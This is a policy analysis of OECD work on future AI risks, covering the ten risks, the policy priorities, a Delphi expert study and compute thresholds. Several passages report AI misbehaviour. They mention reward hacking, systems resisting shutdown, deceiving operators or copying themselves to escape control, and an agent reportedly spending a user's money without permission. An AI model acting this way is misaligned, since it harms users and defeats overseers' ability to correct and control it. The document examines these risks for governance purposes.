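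The OECD's survey had one round. Some members asked for more work on disagreement, and one proposal was to survey the group again later to see whether opinions had changed. The Secretariat said it would consider whether this was feasible and useful. Another proposal was to follow the "Oxford Process", in which scholars debate a controversial topic until they agree on a fair description of their disagreement. The Secretariat noted that members would see drafts of future publications and could check that these described the debates fairly. This is a weaker safeguard because members can comment on a draft without debating the people who gave opposite scores.

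The timing also made the results a little harder to interpret. Some members submitted their answers after the September meeting and may have already seen how colleagues had voted, whereas a Delphi study gives everyone that information at the same stage.

A single round suited the group in one respect, because members had agreed at the start not to force a consensus. Delphi studies can push people towards the middle, since repeatedly defending an outlying view is tiring. On a subject like loss of control, where experts were far apart, a second round might have produced a neater average and hidden the split.

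In June 2024 one member of the Expert Group suggested surveying a broader set of experts about AI safety topics such as risk thresholds, particularly people from universities and civil society, arguing that officials already consulted companies regularly. Such a survey would not have made the group itself larger or more representative. In November 2024 the group heard a presentation on a survey about thresholds for advanced AI systems, according to the OECD (2025).

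## The ten priority risks in the 2024 report

The OECD published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* on 14 November 2024, fourteen months after the Expert Group first discussed its survey ratings. The report covers ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy priorities. *AI's potential futures*, a summary on the OECD's AI website, describes all ten risks as "present today", although the report was a foresight exercise. Most are familiar problems that could become much worse, which is broadly consistent with some members' earlier complaint of a bias towards the familiar.

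### The benefits and the risks

The ten benefits are faster scientific discovery, economic growth, less poverty and inequality, progress on global problems such as climate change, better decisions and forecasts, better production and distribution of information, improved healthcare and education, better jobs, stronger citizens and civil society, and more transparent institutions. For science, the OECD cites AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes. For growth, it cites estimates ranging from a 1–7% rise in world output by 2033 to a "speculative" tenfold increase over several decades if someone builds AGI. Some of the benefits have a matching risk. AI could raise crop yields in poor countries, but rich countries could also pull further ahead because they get the technology first. Employers could hand dangerous or repetitive tasks to machines, but they could also use AI to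 monitor their staff.

Cyberattacks, manipulation and surveillance are risks that involve people using AI against others. Attackers can use it to write convincing phishing messages, search for weaknesses in systems such as power grids, and carry out attacks that used to need an expert. PPC Land's trade-press article *OECD expert group maps future AI landscape* cites the report for an 8% increase in cyberattacks in 2023, to which generative AI contributed. Political campaigns can spread synthetic text and deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video) on a large scale, and the OECD thinks someone may eventually be able to generate whole false histories or online communities. It expects trust in the media and democratic institutions to suffer, although PPC Land notes that some experts consider these fears overblown. Governments can track people by facial recognition and censor them online in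 real time.

Other risks come from the systems themselves. Developers find it hard to specify objectives that match what people want, so a system may pursue goals nobody intended. Their errors can cause misdiagnoses, traffic accidents, market collapses, or failures of the water or electricity supply. Many systems are also opaque, and if nobody can explain a decision, it is hard to correct it or to hold anyone responsible.

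The remaining four risks concern the conditions in which people build and use AI. Companies and countries that race each other may test too little and release unsafe systems. A few companies in a few countries control most advanced development and the computing power it needs, which makes everyone else dependent on them and could give them political power. Regulation lags behind the technology, leaving it unclear who is liable when something goes wrong. Unequal access to AI could widen the gap between rich and poor, within and between countries.

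This list mixes harms with causes of harm. A race between companies causes harm indirectly, by making accidents more likely, and the OECD calls opacity a "cross-cutting" risk that worsens others. Suppose a company rushes out a poorly understood system that shuts down a power grid no regulator was checking. That accident would involve race dynamics, opacity, slow government and critical systems. These four risks are hard to rank because each owes part of its importance to the others.

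### Whether the order is a ranking

The OECD numbers the risks from 1 (cyberattacks) to 10 (inequality) in its summary, but does not call this a ranking there or in the report's abstract. The abstract and DataGuidance's *International*, a legal news item about the report, list only some of the risks, in the same order. The order would also match if both followed the report's headings, so it is not evidence that the experts rated cyberattacks highest.

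The ratings probably decided which risks went into the ten, and early results support this. In September 2023, the OECD used items that had scored well on both scales to describe undesirable futures. In these futures, high-risk models lacked governance, technical tools for safe AI were missing, criminals and others often misused AI, countries raced to the bottom on safety, and benefits and power went to a few. Each of these problems has a counterpart among the final ten risks.

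Neither the abstract nor the summary gives average ratings or variances, so their readers can't tell a nearly unanimous choice from one that split the group. At a meeting on the day of publication, some members asked for a way to make sure that the group's publications reflected disagreement, and one expert suggested presenting the distribution of answers instead of relying on consensus (OECD, 2025).

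Loss of control is the clearest example of what a distribution of the responses would add. The survey included it and respondents were split on it, but it has no heading of its own among the ten risks. A middling average would have kept it off the list, even if many experts ranked it first.

The ten risks leave out several dangers that the OECD or its experts had raised elsewhere. The specialists of October 2022 had listed AI in weapons generally, of which the ten include only cyberattacks. Job losses have no entry of their own, and the OECD deals with displaced workers mainly under its policy priorities. Copyright disputes, the pollution of online data by AI-generated text, and the energy and water that data centres use also have no entries of their own, though the OECD covers them in its 2024 chapter on the future of AI. Some of these dangers may have scored poorly and others may have dropped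 out when the OECD shortened its list of risks, so their absence doesn't mean the experts dismissed them.

### From biased hiring to catastrophe

The OECD illustrates misalignment with a tool for reviewing job applications that is trained on an employer's past hiring decisions and repeats the discrimination in them. The OECD adds that misaligned systems could lead to harmful decisions, "including possible catastrophic consequences", as AI becomes more autonomous and more deeply embedded in the economy.

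The hiring example is fair but limited. The employer wanted good candidates and got a system that favours people who resemble earlier recruits, but an employer who discovers the bias can retrain the system or stop using it. For misalignment to become catastrophic, either the same fault must spread through many important systems before anyone notices, or people must lose the ability to correct it. The OECD hints at the first possibility by mentioning embedded systems but leaves out the second. An official who knew only this example might conclude that regular audits for discrimination would be enough to deal with misalignment.

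The OECD's 2024 chapter supplies the missing argument, which starts with reward hacking. For instance, a social media system told to increase engagement may promote extreme views because they keep people reading. A more capable system might adopt subgoals that its developers did not foresee. It might even resist being switched off, as Russell had argued. If machines could also improve themselves, all this might happen too quickly for people to stay in control.

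The OECD describes reward hacking and unforeseen subgoals directly, but it attributes the arguments about AI being switched off or improving itself only to some experts and includes the objections. It treats AGI as necessary for such scenarios and calls it "hypothetical and highly controversial". Critics think AGI may be so difficult to build that worrying about its misalignment is premature. Few peer-reviewed articles cover the subject, and researchers don't agree on definitions.

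An AI system would not need to match people at everything, as AGI would, to escape their control. It would only need to be good at a few things, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself to other computers. The October 2022 participants had made a similar point when they said that narrow systems could also pose critical risks.

Extinction and loss of control do not appear in the November 2024 summary, although the group's co-chairs had written about an "extinction-level risk" sixteen months earlier. Apart from the catastrophic consequences of misalignment, the gravest outcome in the summary is that powerful companies might help bring about mass surveillance, subjugation or authoritarian rule, which the OECD again attributes to "some experts". AGI appears only among the benefits, as the source of the speculative tenfold growth. This is lopsided, because a technology that could multiply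 the world economy by ten would presumably carry risks on the same scale.

The survey suggests a plausible explanation. Respondents split over loss of control, but they rated the lack of robust methods for aligning AI with human values as one of the most important risks. People worried about discrimination and people worried about machines that resist being switched off both want better alignment methods. Misalignment could therefore enter the ten with broad support, and both groups could accept wording that combines a hiring example with a brief mention of catastrophe.

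### A Delphi study of 272 experts

A larger group of experts has since answered more precise questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November, and 214 completed all three rounds. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study.

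| | OECD survey | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2023 | September 2025 |
| Respondents | Members of the Expert Group, which began with 54 | 272 experts |
| Rounds | One | Three |
| Risks | 43, later merged into 38 | 24 |
| Main question about each risk | How important is it that governments focus on it? | How likely is each of five levels of harm? |
| Time horizon | 10–20 years, suggested for actionability only | Five years |
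| Who rated a risk | Any member | Experts in that area, between 34 and 163 per risk |
| Scope for action | A separate rating from 0 to 10 | A second scenario with "pragmatic" safeguards |

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. If an expert gave 5 points to negligible, 10 to minor, 30 to substantial, 35 to severe and 20 to catastrophic, the expected severity would be 3.55 and the chance of catastrophe 20%. This method avoids the main weakness of the OECD's importance scale, which combined probability and severity in one score.

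If governments and companies take no additional measures, five risks have the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
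| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers systems whose abilities, such as deception, weapons design or self-replication, could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The differences in expected severity are too small to rank the five. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic and cost-effective safeguards, none fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

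Cyberattacks, racing, concentrated power and false information are prominent in both exercises. The most obvious difference is environmental harm, which is not among the OECD's ten risks but still had a 12% chance of catastrophe in the Delphi study even with safeguards. The Delphi study also addresses loss of control much more directly. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a companion web page, defines misalignment as AI acting against human goals or ethical standards, possibly using deception to seek power or to spread. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment at about 17% without further measures and 9% with them, which is far more specific than the OECD's "possible catastrophic consequences".

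The probabilities are also easy to misread. Either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, but the financial loss is much less severe. It is about a thousandth of the world's annual output. At $10 million per life, a value in the range that American regulators use, a million deaths would equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. This probably explains how a risk like false information could reach 12.8%. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They also warn against combining the probabilities. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely, but that calculation would be wrong here because these risks overlap and tend to occur together.

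The way the experts were selected is another reason to expect high estimates. Some nominated themselves, and of the 826 whose invitations the researchers could track, only 20% completed the survey. Experts rated severity only in areas they knew, where they may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse event, the death of more than 800 million people. The experts were also not entirely separate from the OECD's circle, since Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the study's many authors, attended the October 2022 workshop.

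The ranking depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. They spread their votes widely, and even weapons and cyberattacks got only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but twentieth by expected severity. The OECD's question about importance for governments differed from both because it mixed concern with responsibility. Saeri and colleagues asked about responsibility separately, and the experts assigned most of it to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable.

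After three rounds, the experts mostly agreed that the expected harm was substantial but still differed sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were, particularly for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, which have no historical record. This makes it less likely that respondents to the OECD's survey were split over loss of control only because it had a single round.

### What incident counts measure

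The OECD also tracks reports of AI *incidents*, in which AI causes actual harm, and *hazards*, which are potential dangers. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor finds them through a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. For *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published on 16 February 2026, analysts sorted the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. They found that some themes took up a growing share of the coverage, some took up a shrinking share, and others came and went.

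One type of incident can become more common even as its share of all incidents falls. If the press reports 20 privacy cases out of 100 incidents one year and 30 out of 300 the next, privacy cases have risen by half, but their share has fallen from 20% to 10%.

The overall total also needs care, because much of its increase may be due to journalists writing more about AI in general. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation of the monitor's data, shows that the number of reported incidents is rising but their rate relative to all AI-related events in the news is stable. On the monitor's own page, the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. TIME reported that the rise is uneven across types of risk, and that Simon Mylius, a researcher who classifies incidents, was helping to adapt techniques from disease surveillance to deal with the "noise" in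 media reports. Saeri and colleagues drew on his work for their severity scale.

Expert ratings and incident counts can differ without either being wrong. The experts estimated harm that might still happen, weighted by its severity, whereas the monitor records events that journalists have already noticed. In a simple count, a deepfake of a politician and a regional blackout are one incident each. The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that many failures never become public. Some of the experts' main concerns, such as "concentration of power" and "race dynamics", cannot be counted the way frauds can because they are not events, although the press can report related events such as a merger or the release of a badly tested product.

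Three years without a rare disaster would provide very little evidence about whether the Delphi experts had judged its risk correctly. They gave many of their risks about a 10% chance of happening within five years, which is equivalent to roughly 2% each year. An event with a 2% annual chance has a 94% chance of not happening in the first three years.

Incident data are more useful for frequent harms such as fraud and cybercrime, where past cases can help experts anchor their estimates. The data could also help test the Delphi forecasts when the five years end in 2030, at least for deaths and financial losses. The OECD's ratings cannot be tested this way, because no future event could show that a risk deserved an 8 for importance rather than a 6.

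## The ten policy priorities and what governments have done about them

The OECD's November 2024 report ends with ten priorities for governments, drawn from a longer list of policy options that the Expert Group rated alongside the risks.

### What the OECD asks for

The table condenses the OECD's summary of the priorities. The third column, which pairs each priority with a risk, is an interpretation, because the summary does not do this.

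| Priority | What governments should do | Main risk it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Liability rules | Make clear who is responsible when an AI system causes harm | Lack of accountability |
| Bans on certain uses | Prohibit uses that can severely infringe human rights or are prone to misuse | Surveillance, manipulation |
| Disclosure | Require developers to reveal how they built and tested their models, especially for high-risk uses | Opacity |
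| Risk management | See that organisations assess harms before deployment and monitor systems afterwards | Failures in critical systems |
| Restraint of races | Agree global safety standards, so that nobody gains by cutting corners | Race dynamics |
| Safety research | Fund work on alignment, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on testing for dangerous abilities | Misalignment, opacity |
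| Preparing workers | Retrain people, and consider futures in which AI greatly changes wages and employment | Inequality |
| Civil society | Involve citizens' organisations in AI policy and help them use AI themselves | Manipulation, loss of trust |
| Concentration of power | Protect competition, strengthen regulators and support technology that everyone can use | Concentration of power |
| Specific benefits | Encourage AI for chosen goals such as healthcare or climate | None directly |

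Cyberattacks come first in the OECD's list of risks, yet no priority deals with them directly.

Much of the list restates the OECD's AI Recommendation, which governments had already adopted. Liability rules and bans go further, usually need legislation, and leave some parties worse off, such as a company that has to pay damages or withdraw a product.

The experts' preferences differed slightly from the ten priorities. The OECD's 2024 chapter on the future of AI named five options that the experts agreed were the most important: liability rules, a duty for AI systems to identify themselves as AI, research on evaluating systems and preventing accidents, bans on certain uses or outputs, and "controlled training and deployment of high-risk AI models and systems". The first four appear among the ten priorities in some form, although the duty to identify as AI has become a broader call for information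 about models.

The fifth priority is weaker in the summary, where the OECD describes risk management as a job for organisations that deploy AI. Control over training would apply earlier and could prevent a company from building a dangerous model. This matters for loss of control because a system that could escape its operators might be dangerous before anyone deploys it.

According to the OECD, members seemed to agree in September 2023 that a full ban on advanced AI would be harmful and that more controlled release might help. Moratoriums and international declarations on the risks of AGI received less support in the survey, and neither is among the ten priorities.

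### The gap analysis and the starting point in 2024

According to the OECD, by June 2024 the draft report included the gap analysis that the Expert Group had planned from the start. The analysis was meant to show where policy action had begun and where it was still missing, which could make it the most useful part of the report for officials.

The OECD's web summary includes very little of this, and the only gap it identifies clearly is in foresight. Governments already had foresight programmes, including an OECD network called the Government Foresight Community, but the OECD wanted them to invest more in foresight on AI.

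The OECD's 2024 chapter describes the starting point in more detail. In November 2023, 28 governments and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, promising to co-operate on safe AI. This was a first step towards restraining races, but the declaration is a statement of intent and sets no common safety standard for companies to meet. Governments also put a lot of money into research through their national AI strategies. The OECD still judged that assurances of safety had not kept up with AI's growing capabilities.

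Risk management had its own mandate from ministers, who met in May 2024 and told the Digital Policy Committee to develop practical guidance on the AI Recommendation through AIGO. The OECD cites this instruction as background to its guidance on responsible AI. The instruction came six months before the report on future risks, so the report cannot have prompted it. In the EU, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed binding duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

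The OECD's *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market* (2026) finds that governments mostly rely on existing labour-market policies to support workers. AI-specific measures are most developed for skills and for helping firms adopt the technology. Guidance on privacy, transparency and accountability at work is still emerging.

The evidence on concentration of power is mixed. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) calculates that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, with sharp declines in every market segment. Developers without competition would have had little reason to cut prices so far. But models can be cheap and still depend on a few owners of computing power, a dependence that worried Expert Group members in June 2024. One member also thought that research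 had become less creative because it had shifted from universities to companies. Prices don't show how much political influence large AI companies have, which is the other half of the OECD's concern.

Progress on the last two priorities is harder to judge. Almost any public consultation could count as empowering civil society, and almost any grant for medical AI as targeting a benefit.

### Liability after the EU dropped its directive

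Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system misses a tumour. Under ordinary fault-based law, the patient has to prove that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused harm. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, proving causation may be impossible. The hospital can blame the developer, who can blame the hospital for using the system badly.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such cases easier. It would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. If the patient proved that the developer had broken a relevant duty, a court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's wrong output, unless the developer showed otherwise.

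In February 2025, three months after the OECD had put liability first on its list, the Commission marked the proposed directive for withdrawal in its annual work programme because it foresaw no agreement. In May, the European Student Think Tank's *Closing the gap fair victim compensation in the EU AI liability regime* (2025) still presented the directive as the new Commission's opportunity to close a gap in compensation for victims. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October.

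The EU still has its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can presume some of these elements if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination alone, so a job applicant rejected by the biased hiring tool in the OECD's example of misalignment would have to rely on other laws.

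AI agents add another difficulty because they act for the user. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes a case in which OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without permission. A rule could place the loss on the user who gave the agent access, on OpenAI or on the shop that accepted the order. Any of these rules would be clear, as the OECD asks, but they would give people very different reasons to be careful. ARI found that policymakers had only begun to deal with such problems.

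National rules may also fail when the developer, the data centre and the victim are in three different countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that such cross-border harms are built into AI supply chains and will become more frequent and more severe. It looks for models in other fields, including compensation for vaccine injuries and liability for nuclear accidents. The OECD's own Nuclear Energy Agency looks after the Paris Convention of 1960, which makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable whether or not it was at fault, requires it to have insurance or other cover, and generally settles which country's courts hear the claims. The treaty works partly because a reactor has one operator and a fixed location. Thousands of users may adapt an AI model, so the first dispute would be over who counts as its operator.

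### Bans on uses of AI

The OECD's report uses "red line" to mean a use of AI that governments should ban, while some other writers use the term to mean a capability that no system should have.

The EU has the best-known set of bans. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited, among other things, harmful manipulation, social scoring, building face databases from images collected indiscriminately from the internet, and most inference of emotions at work and in schools. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow circumstances. The law firm White & Case notes that the Digital Omnibus amended the Act in 2026. The amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people, and the ban took effect in December 2026, according to *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, 2026).

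These bans fit the OECD's second priority well, but the EU adopted the original list months before the OECD's report appeared, so they were not a response to it. They also address only some of the ten risks. The Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and none of its bans deals with losing control of a system.

On the day the OECD published the report, one Expert Group member suggested studying how to prohibit harmful practices without also losing useful applications, according to the OECD. A carelessly worded ban on reading people's emotions, for instance, might stop a system that notices when a lorry driver is falling asleep. The EU avoided this by not counting fatigue as an emotion and by allowing medical and safety uses. The OECD's list is too general to show such details, which decide whether a ban does more good than harm.

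Campaigners have meanwhile pushed for international limits. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the group helped present at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. It also describes a later meeting in London of more than 140 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. In November 2025, The Future Society helped run an expert workshop on AI incidents with GPAI and the OECD. The workshop shows that the campaign had contact with the OECD's experts, but not that either shaped the other's proposals.

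### Disclosure by frontier developers

Of the ten priorities, lawmakers have moved fastest on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit severe risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), it will be the first state law to require annual independent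 audits, starting in 2028.

The audit requirement addresses a weakness in the other two laws. A developer that publishes a framework discloses its plans, but outsiders also need a way to learn whether it followed them.

Since August 2025, the EU has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training and keep technical documentation for regulators. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Much of this information goes to officials rather than the public, which helps enforcement but limits what researchers and journalists can examine.

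The timing of these laws and their resemblance to the OECD's advice are not enough to credit the OECD with them. California's law followed a long argument within the state, including the governor's veto of a tougher bill in September 2024, two months before the OECD's report. The OECD's direct contribution is a voluntary scheme in which developers of advanced AI answer a common set of questions about their practices. The scheme grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. A working paper on the responses gives preliminary findings from 20 companies in various countries and sectors, on matters such as how they identify and manage risks (OECD, 2025). The common questions make companies easier to compare, but a company with something to hide can decline to take part.

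### Public money for safety research

Governments fund AI research. The OECD's 2024 chapter reports that the EU allocated €1 billion a year to AI, including research and development, and that the United States managed billions of dollars for defence and civilian projects in 2023. France's national AI research programme had about €700 million, or 45% of the country's AI strategy budget. Estimates for China in 2018 ranged from $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion.

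None of these figures separates safety research from other AI spending. A government could double its AI budget, spend the whole increase on faster chips, and still appear to be a generous supporter of research. The OECD asks specifically for work on alignment, on understanding how models produce their outputs, and on testing for abilities that could lead to accidents or misuse.

The sums that governments have clearly labelled as safety funding are much smaller than the EU's €1 billion a year, even allowing for other spending by the Canadian and British AI institutes. Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. Britain's AI Security Institute opened an international fund for alignment research in July 2025 with about £15 million, part of it from companies and philanthropists.

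The OECD's lack of figures on public spending on AI safety is surprising, because it specialises in comparable statistics and has long collected data on research spending from its members. If it published these figures every year, governments could see whether they were following the sixth priority and which of them were leaving the work to others.

### Nuclear energy, biological weapons and other analogies

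Alongside the priorities, the Expert Group studied the comparisons people make when debating how to govern AI, including those with nuclear energy and biological weapons. According to the OECD, the group aimed to find out which aspects of each comparison fit AI and what lessons followed.

The members had already disagreed about one of these analogies in September 2023, when they discussed treaties like those on nuclear weapons. One expert said the comparison could harm progress, arguing that a nuclear explosion is visible while the damage from AI is hidden because AI is part of everyday life. Others replied that radiation is invisible too, and wanted a clear account of the similarities and differences.

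Ease of copying is probably a more important difference than visibility. Nuclear treaties depend on inspection, and inspectors can look for enriched uranium because it is scarce and hard to make. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. The specialised chips and large data centres used for training are closer to uranium, since few companies make the chips and a large data centre is hard to hide. The nuclear analogy is therefore more useful for training the biggest models than for the spread of models that already exist.

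An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) concludes that the differences matter more than the similarities, because dozens of firms and countries develop AI. It recommends learning from efforts to control cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons, and concentrating on norms of responsible behaviour. However, the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining it. What the convention allows depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow a dangerous germ to develop a vaccine but not a weapon. Bans on uses of AI often depend on purpose too, which makes them similarly hard to enforce.

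*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works and divides the lessons they draw into four areas: early governance of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Someone who rejects an arms-control treaty for AI might still think that developers should need a licence, as nuclear plants do. The review acknowledges that critics often object that the two fields differ, but argues that historical analogies can still inform policy.

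In June 2024, one Expert Group member suggested that companies that rent out computing power could perhaps suspend a customer's account when an AI project shows warning signs, as banks can when a card payment looks fraudulent. Most AI rules apply to developers and leave these companies out.

At that meeting the OECD told members that a draft paper on the analogies was under way and that they would soon receive it for review. None of the first 57 papers in the OECD's AI series, which run into 2026, is on the subject. The OECD may have used the material elsewhere or dropped it. Its web page for the group has no information on what happened to the draft and no summary of the fourth meeting, which took place while members were working on the report.

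### Whether the priorities are too general to use

The ten priorities give little help to a government that has to choose among them. The OECD's summary includes no costs, deadlines or guidance on what to do when priorities conflict, as some do. For example, the OECD wants to counter concentrated power partly by supporting technology that everyone can use, but its 2024 chapter warns that openly available models, which may stop a few firms from taking the whole market, can have weak safeguards or none. A strict safety standard might slow an AI race but also drive out small companies that cannot afford to comply.

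The usual defence is that countries can agree only on general aims. Several Expert Group members argued something similar in September 2023, advising the OECD to keep the consensus at a high level because specifics tended to divide people. They had a point, since at the same meeting one expert thought data protection law might be the best way to manage some of AI's harms, while another wanted governments to build up their capacity to regulate AI specifically. Business at OECD, which represents companies there, wants rules that build on existing law and avoid unnecessary fragmentation. White & Case finds that countries have already taken substantially different approaches. If the OECD had recommended a particular liability statute, it would probably have lost the support of some governments whose delegates had to clear the report.

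This justifies letting each country choose its method, but it is a poor reason not to rank the priorities. The OECD had average ratings of importance and actionability for the options in its survey, and could have published them as the experts' opinions without asking any government to endorse them.

General advice can also be easy to check. The expert who wanted more capacity to regulate named four conditions for it: money and technical skill for the regulator, legal power to impose penalties, enough international co-operation to stop companies from moving elsewhere, and political support. Any country could accept these conditions, and an official could quickly find out whether their own regulator has the power to fine. The advice to "establish clear rules" on liability offers no similar way to check whether a government has followed it. The EU could abandon its liability directive and still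 say it was following the OECD's advice, because it has revised its product law.

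## Four kinds of threshold for advanced AI

The Expert Group favoured controlling the training and deployment of high-risk models. To do that, a government first has to decide which models are high-risk. In July 2024 the OECD opened its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* to ask the public how to make that decision. It linked the consultation to the Expert Group's work and to a summit in Seoul two months earlier, where 27 countries and 16 AI companies had committed to setting thresholds.

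A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, above which additional mitigations are necessary. Fixing it in advance matters because a company that has just spent heavily on a model will be tempted to judge the model's risks acceptable, whatever they are.

Three papers contain most of the arguments, and consultation participants recommended them most often. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains what each type of threshold is for. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends training compute as a first filter, and *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues against relying on it. The first two papers came from the research centre GovAI, and Jonas Schuett, a co-author of the first, later led the OECD's survey. Much of the survey's vocabulary therefore comes from researchers who favour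 thresholds.

| Threshold | What it measures | Who can check it | What crossing it usually triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculations used to train the model | The developer, even before training; the company that supplies the computing power | Notice to a regulator, tests and a risk assessment |
| Capability | What the model can do, together with adequate mitigations | Anyone with enough access to test the model | Stronger safeguards, or a pause if the developer has none |
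| Red line | A capability that is unacceptable whatever the mitigations | Anyone with enough access to test the model | A halt to development, or withdrawal of the system |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Nobody directly; assessors can only estimate it | Closer scrutiny or more mitigation before release |

"Red line" has its survey meaning here, not that of the OECD's 2024 report.

### Counting training compute

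For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two calculations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust it.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below the 10^26 that the United States used in a 2023 executive order. Meta published almost exactly these figures for two of its Llama models in 2024. The smaller one would have crossed the EU's threshold if it had been trained on about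 24 trillion tokens.

Operations can also be counted from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres at the time, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 1,000 of them would take about a year to reach 10^25, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A company that rents out chips can notice a job of this size without seeing the customer's data or code. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips alone cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so a compute threshold mostly affects developers who can afford to comply.

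Compute is also the easiest of the four measures to apply before a model exists, because developers plan large training runs in detail. This is an advantage when the risk is loss of control, since a dangerous system might escape its operators before anyone finishes testing it.

### The dispute over compute as a first filter

The case for compute thresholds depends on three correlations. More compute reduces a model's errors in predicting text, a model with fewer errors tends to have more abilities, and a more able model can do more harm. Heim and Koessler accept that each correlation is imperfect and that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". They therefore want it to trigger only notification, testing and some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft. The test results should decide what else the developer has to do. The EU's rules for online platforms work similarly. A platform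 with 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess its risks, although that number doesn't mark the point at which a platform becomes dangerous.

Hooker, who ran a research lab at the AI company Cohere, doubts that the chain is reliable enough even for this use. Small models have improved so quickly that many now beat much larger ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's errors will fall with more compute, but not when a particular ability will appear. No government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26.

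She also finds the count easy to manipulate. The rules she examined did not specify how to treat a system made of several models, or a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The American order had a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. One model exceeded it sixfold without seeming more dangerous than its predecessors, and a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the training data.

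Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the threshold's purpose, which is to select models for further testing. This answers the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, because the tests will clear them at moderate cost. It is a much less effective answer for dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody has to test them. The EU partly addresses this gap by also letting the European Commission designate models on other grounds, such as their abilities or number of users.

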